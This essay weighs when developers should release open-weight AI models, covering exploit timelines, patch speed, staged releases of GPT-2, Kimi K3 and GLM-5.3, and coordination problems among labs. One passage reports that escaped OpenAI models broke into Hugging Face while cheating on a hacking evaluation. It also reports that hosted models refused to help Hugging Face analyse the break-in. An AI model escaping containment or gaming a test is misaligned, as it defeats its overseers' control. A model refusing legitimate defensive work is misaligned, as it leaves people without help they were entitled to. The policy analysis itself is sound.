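The $1,000 figure leaves out a lot of preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early trials and a realistic offline test environment. A real attacker could skip the offline environment but would probably also have some failures. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Around $100,000 of computing produced no successful attack on Google's Chrome.

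These results still mean that a monthly release schedule is too slow for a browser whose code is public. Suppose developers publish fixes at random times, each fix goes into the next release, and an attacker needs two days to build a working attack from it. With a release every four weeks, users are exposed to the attack for an average of 12 days before they can get the update. With weekly releases, the average is 1.8 days, or 3 days if the attacker needs only 12 hours.

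Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, which removes most of this exposure. Ament and colleagues think weekly updates may still be too slow, and suggest that developers keep fixes private until they release them. Users would then be exposed only between the update's release and when they install it. But attackers can also work from compiled programs during that time. Mythos Preview built eight attacks from Windows fixes without seeing the source code.

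Once a capable open-weight model is public, defenders no longer have months to install new fixes. A company that installed an April fix by August was safe from anyone who used GLM-5.3 to exploit that flaw, but it has only a day or two to install a fix that appears in November. Real attacks already happen this fast. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in Marimo, another program, in under ten hours. The best use of the lag before release may therefore be to set up automatic updates and faster software releases, which keep helping after the model is public.

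### When the defender needs an open model

Early access to a model helps defenders only if it will do the work they ask for. Hosted models, for example, refused to help Hugging Face analyze its July 2026 break-in. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on a hacking evaluation.

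Hugging Face's team instead used GLM-5.2 to help reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and access keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face also kept sensitive data on its own machines.

Hugging Face got more help from a weaker model that complied with its requests than from stronger ones that refused. It distributes open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the refusals were a real problem. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. A program like this could have solved the problem without open weights if Hugging Face had enrolled before the attack and been willing to send the data to an outside provider.

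### Why biology is different

Software developers can search their own code for flaws before an attacker does, and once they have a fix they can copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Defenders against disease can rarely do either. They might use a stronger model to learn seven months early which viruses someone could soon make, but they could not vaccinate everybody against every candidate.

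Even when scientists know exactly which virus they face, a vaccine takes longer than the lag. Researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and 11 months later Britain authorized the first vaccine to have completed large trials. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but about half the world's people were still not fully vaccinated at the end of 2021.

Some defences work against many diseases, so people can build them without knowing what an attacker will choose. These defences also take years to put in place. The US government published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010, and more than a decade later it was still largely voluntary. If a country needs four years to pass and enforce a screening law, a seven-month lag covers about 15 percent of that time, so its government would have to start well before any hosted model reaches the dangerous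 level.

### When a fixed capability becomes less dangerous

Suppose a published model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software people use on the day of its release. If developers fix a share f of them and each user installs a share i of the fixes, the average user is still exposed to

1,000 × (1 − f × i) flaws.

If both shares are 90 percent, 190 flaws remain. If developers fix only 12 percent, the share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had fixed by November, 892 remain.

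Developers also introduce new flaws when they write new code, but they can check that code with a better model before shipping it, which should leave fewer and fewer flaws for the old model to find. If a developer does this every time and updates users automatically, a model released today will probably be a weak tool for hacking that developer's software in a few years. It may stay dangerous for much longer to anyone running old software.

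In biology, a fixed capability can become more dangerous even if nobody learns anything new. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination by around 1980, after eradicating the disease. Most people born since then have no immunity, so a smallpox outbreak could now spread more easily than one in 1970.

Some biological defences can nevertheless be updated faster than some computers. A DNA supplier that already screens orders can add a newly worrying sequence to its list within a day and check every customer's orders against it. A hospital scanner that no longer gets updates from its manufacturer may remain open to an attack found years earlier with a public model.

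## When to release, and what each view implies

If defenders can reduce the harm a model would do, its developer can make a release safer by waiting. Developers have waited from a few days to nine months, though not always for safety reasons.

### How developers have chosen their dates

OpenAI made the first well-known staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write convincing paragraphs. In February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on November 5. Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the larger versions with outside researchers. By November it had seen no strong evidence of harm. But two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan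 and Vanya Cohen, had already published a copy similar in size to the largest version in August, trained on about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI twice delayed the release of its open-weight language model, gpt-oss. In June 2025, chief executive Sam Altman moved the release to later in the summer because of an unexpected research result. On July 11, he postponed it again for more safety tests and gave no new date, so the company was free to wait for the results. OpenAI published the weights on August 5.

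Moonshot AI set the release date for Kimi K3's weights in advance. It opened hosted access on July 16, 2026, and put a countdown to July 27 on the page where the weights would appear. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, leaving four days to act on the finding that K3 could sometimes complete an attack on a simulated company network. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the weights came out on schedule. There is no sign that any result would have changed the date. Still, the testers reported before the release, which was an improvement on GLM-5.2, a model CAISI (2026) finished assessing 22 days after its weights came out.

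Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights in July but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had tested the model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It had published Inkling-Small's weights by the end of the month.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on August 14, 2026, and promised to release the weights two weeks after launch. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knows of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

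Z.ai announced the release on August 28. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, dates the files to August 25, so the wait lasted 11 to 14 days. Kimi K3's weights had also come out 11 days after its launch, without a stated safety reason. Z.ai's pause was therefore unusual for its purpose rather than its length, and how Z.ai used the time is what matters.

Z.ai said in its launch statement, quoted in Interconnects AI's *GLM-5.3*, that selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, then other users would get access, and the weights would be released last. On its own servers, Z.ai screened requests with a classifier and monitored the model's written reasoning. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios.

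Z.ai also keeps a public register of software flaws its models have helped find. An earlier noze article, also called *GLM-5.3*, reports that the register listed 2,436 flaws on August 18. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 98 percent secret, as is normal while maintainers write fixes. Unless Z.ai had reported most of the flaws months earlier, many maintainers cannot have had the industry's usual 90 days to fix them before the weights came out.

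Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, released with the weights, gives benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no results from the safety work. Z.ai has not made clear which partners tested the model, whether they tried removing its refusals, whether Z.ai changed the weights in response, or what finding would have made it wait longer. Thinking Machines was more open about Inkling, naming four outside organizations that tested the model before release and describing what each looked for. FAR.AI, for example, tested for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

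Z.ai's screening and monitoring do not cover downloaded copies. The licence for the full model adds one check, a Z.ai security review for hosting companies whose corporate group takes in more than $10 billion a year. Only a few giant cloud companies meet that threshold.

The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a version less than half the size of the full model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published Flash's weights while those of the full model were still pending. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. The model card gives hacking scores only for the full model, so it is unclear how much of that model's hacking ability became public early through Flash.

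### What a stage has to achieve

A stage is useful only if people learn something from it, or do something during it, that makes the next stage safer. Thinking Machines gives each stage a job:

- Early hosted access lets defenders find and fix flaws.
- Hosted fine-tuning lets them build tools that detect attacks.
- Access to the model's internals lets vetted researchers study how its safeguards fail.
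- Monitored public access shows how people try to misuse the model.

Two weeks of monitoring before release will not reveal much, because an attacker who knows when the weights are due can stay off the monitored service until then and lose very little.

Each stage of a release must also allow for a decision to wait. Z.ai said it would publish GLM-5.3's weights when the safety evaluations were complete, and also that it would publish them in two weeks. If a partner had found a serious problem on the thirteenth day, the company would have had to break one of these promises.

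The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI gives priority to the evidence. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk from the model itself and from the altered versions that others are likely to make. The developer can release a green model for download immediately. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, such as hosted access while evaluators finish their work. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after release, the developer can only pass the problem to hosting platforms and defenders under the framework.

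Deciding where one zone ends and the next begins is the hard part. Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It has promised to publish conditions under which it would stop.

### When waiting stops paying

Waiting to release a model avoids the harm it would have done in the meantime but gives up the benefits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that open weights would bring benefits worth 5 a month and at first do harm worth 12 a month, but defenders with early access can reduce that harm by 3 every month. After three months, release would do harm worth 3 a month, which is less than the benefits.

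| Month of waiting | Harm avoided | Benefit forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Second | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The developer should wait three months, for a total gain of 12. If defenders had no access, the harm would stay at 12 a month however long the developer waited, so waiting would postpone the harm without reducing it.

If a rival will publish equal weights after two months, the public gets the harm and the benefits from then on anyway, so a developer gains nothing by waiting a third month. In general, if a rival will publish in k months, a developer that waits w months delays public access by the smaller of w and k. With GPT-2, k was about six months, and OpenAI probably achieved little by holding back the largest version for ten more weeks after the Brown students published theirs.

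Waiting longer than k can still help a little if the second model would reach people who would not have used the rival's, for instance because the second model is cheaper to run.

Developers rarely know k. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each month that a rival publishes. That gives a median of about two months, which is close to the median for the seven record-setting releases since January 2025. The second month of waiting matters only if no rival has published in the first, the third only if none has published in the first two, and so on. The expected delay from waiting six months is

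1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ = 2.9 months.

The first month delays public access by a full month, and the sixth by about five days.

As a rival's release becomes more likely, the public has less to gain or lose from a developer's waiting, but the developer's own losses don't shrink, because its customers can leave at any time. When Z.ai also postponed paid programming access to GLM-5.3, one customer complained that each day of delay cost tens of thousands more, according to KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI*. So a long wait can be good for the public but hard for a company to justify to its investors.

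### The least cautious developer sets the date

If several developers have equally capable models, the first to publish decides for all of them, and that is often the developer that thinks the danger is smallest. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of them could take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value badly enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

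Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

With ten developers it is 65 percent. The same effect applies to release dates. Suppose five developers each independently choose a wait between zero and 12 months, with every length equally likely. The average wait is six months, but the shortest of the five averages two months.

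Real developers' mistakes are not fully independent, since developers use similar tests and read the same research. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10 percent. The true chance is probably between 10 and 41 percent.

GPT-2 is a small example. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, also built a copy and announced in June 2019 that it would soon be public, but decided against publishing it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. The Brown students published theirs two months later, so the public got a copy anyway. This did not matter much because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. When a model is safe, the least cautious developer is right to release it because waiting has no benefit.

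Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The developers can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, as Leahy and OpenAI did. Each can set a stricter standard for release, in case it is the one making the mistake. To reduce the group's risk to 10 percent, each of the five would have to cut its own chance of a wrong release to about 2 percent. Or they can all agree to follow a joint decision. If three of the five must agree that a model is safe, the chance of a wrong release falls to 0.9 percent, again assuming independent errors.

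Requiring all five to agree would create the opposite problem. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, at least one will block it 41 percent of the time.

### Why coordination is hard

Developers who wanted to agree on release dates would first need to know what models the others have, but companies keep their unreleased models secret. Regulators may also treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as collusion under competition law. And many of the developers are on opposite sides of the rivalry between the United States and China.

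A company can also lose its place in the rankings while it tests a model carefully. Interconnects AI estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Chinese labs can use those months to improve their own models. Z.ai's share price depends partly on its benchmark scores, so the company has another reason not to wait.

Warnings from competitors have little influence here. On August 17, three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing models, so Z.ai had an obvious reason to discount the warning, and it published the weights on schedule.

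Interconnects AI assumes these skills will spread: "If not GLM-5.3, then another model." That is often true of a single company's decision, but every developer can make the same argument, which makes it harder to persuade any of them to wait.

A short wait that applies to everyone looks more achievable than an agreement about particular models. If each developer gave government testers a month with its finished model before publishing the weights, every release would come a month later and the order would stay the same. Each company would only need to see that its rivals were also waiting, without having to trust their judgment. A newcomer could still ignore the rule, and a company might break it to win customers, but the temptation would be smaller than with a six-month wait.

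### One model under the four views

A hypothetical developer has just finished a model and wants to publish its weights. In hacking, the model matches the best hosted model of four months ago, at the short end of the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI measured. The best weights already public match the best hosted model of six months ago. A rival will probably publish an equally capable model in about two months.

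The new model completes the simulated network attack in three of ten runs, compared with one in ten for the best public model, and each run costs $46. In biology it adds nothing to what is already public.

| View | Required before release | Measured fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish dangerous weights | Outside tests showing that the model is not dangerous even without its refusals | How often an altered version succeeds against defended networks |
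| Judge each release by what it adds | A comparison with the best public model, giving both the same extra training | Whether equally capable weights are already public |
| Rely on chips as a limit | An estimate of the computing each kind of harm needs, and customer checks by hosts | The cost of one successful attack |
| Use the delay for defence | Evidence that defenders have had models this strong and have used them | The share of exposed systems with fixes installed |

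On the first view, the developer should keep these weights private. The model's three successes against a network with no active defenders do not show that it could break into a real company, but this view places the burden on the developer to show that it could not. Meanwhile, the developer could sell hosted access, or give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, as Özcan and colleagues suggest for some advanced models. The model's four-month lag behind the frontier makes no difference here, because it does not measure how dangerous the model is.

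Someone who judges the release by what it adds would first want more data. With only ten runs of each model, chance could easily explain why one succeeded three times and the other once. A hundred runs of each would show whether the success rate had really tripled. If it had, the release would give attackers that advantage for about two months, until the rival caught up. The developer would have to weigh this against two months of benefits.

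Tse and colleagues would scrutinize a model less the further it falls below the best hosted models. That could be too lenient in this case. Attackers cannot easily use hosted models for hacking, so a new release helps them to the extent that it is more capable than the open models they already have.

These numbers are strong evidence against the third view. At $46 a run and three successes in ten, a completed attack costs about $153, which almost any criminal can afford. Access to chips would still limit someone who wanted to run 10,000 copies at once, so customer checks would help against attacks on that scale. For break-ins at small companies, anyone who had relied on chip limits would need one of the other three answers. If a completed attack cost a million dollars instead, access to chips would be a real constraint, at least until prices fell.

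For the fourth view, the most important fact is that hosted models reached this level four months ago. If defenders could use those models from the start, they have had about 122 days. By the rough timetable in the previous section, a well-placed defender needs 74 days and has finished, while a slow one needs 266 and has 144 to go. The rival will publish in about 60 days. This view would therefore support waiting for up to two months and using the time to help hospitals, factories and other slow defenders, even though many of them will not finish. If the company that hosts the stronger model had given almost no one access, the defenders' work would have barely begun.

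Changing only the rival's release date changes some of these answers considerably. If the rival had published yesterday, the second and fourth views would both allow release today, because waiting would no longer protect anyone. People who hold the first view would disagree with each other. Those who reason from option value would see little left to preserve by waiting, while those who would publish only what is safe in itself would still refuse. If the nearest rival were a year away, the fourth view would support waiting the full 144 days for the slow defenders, and under the second view a year of easier attacks would count against release. The developer has to estimate how far away the rival is from how quickly others have caught up before, because no test of the model can measure it.
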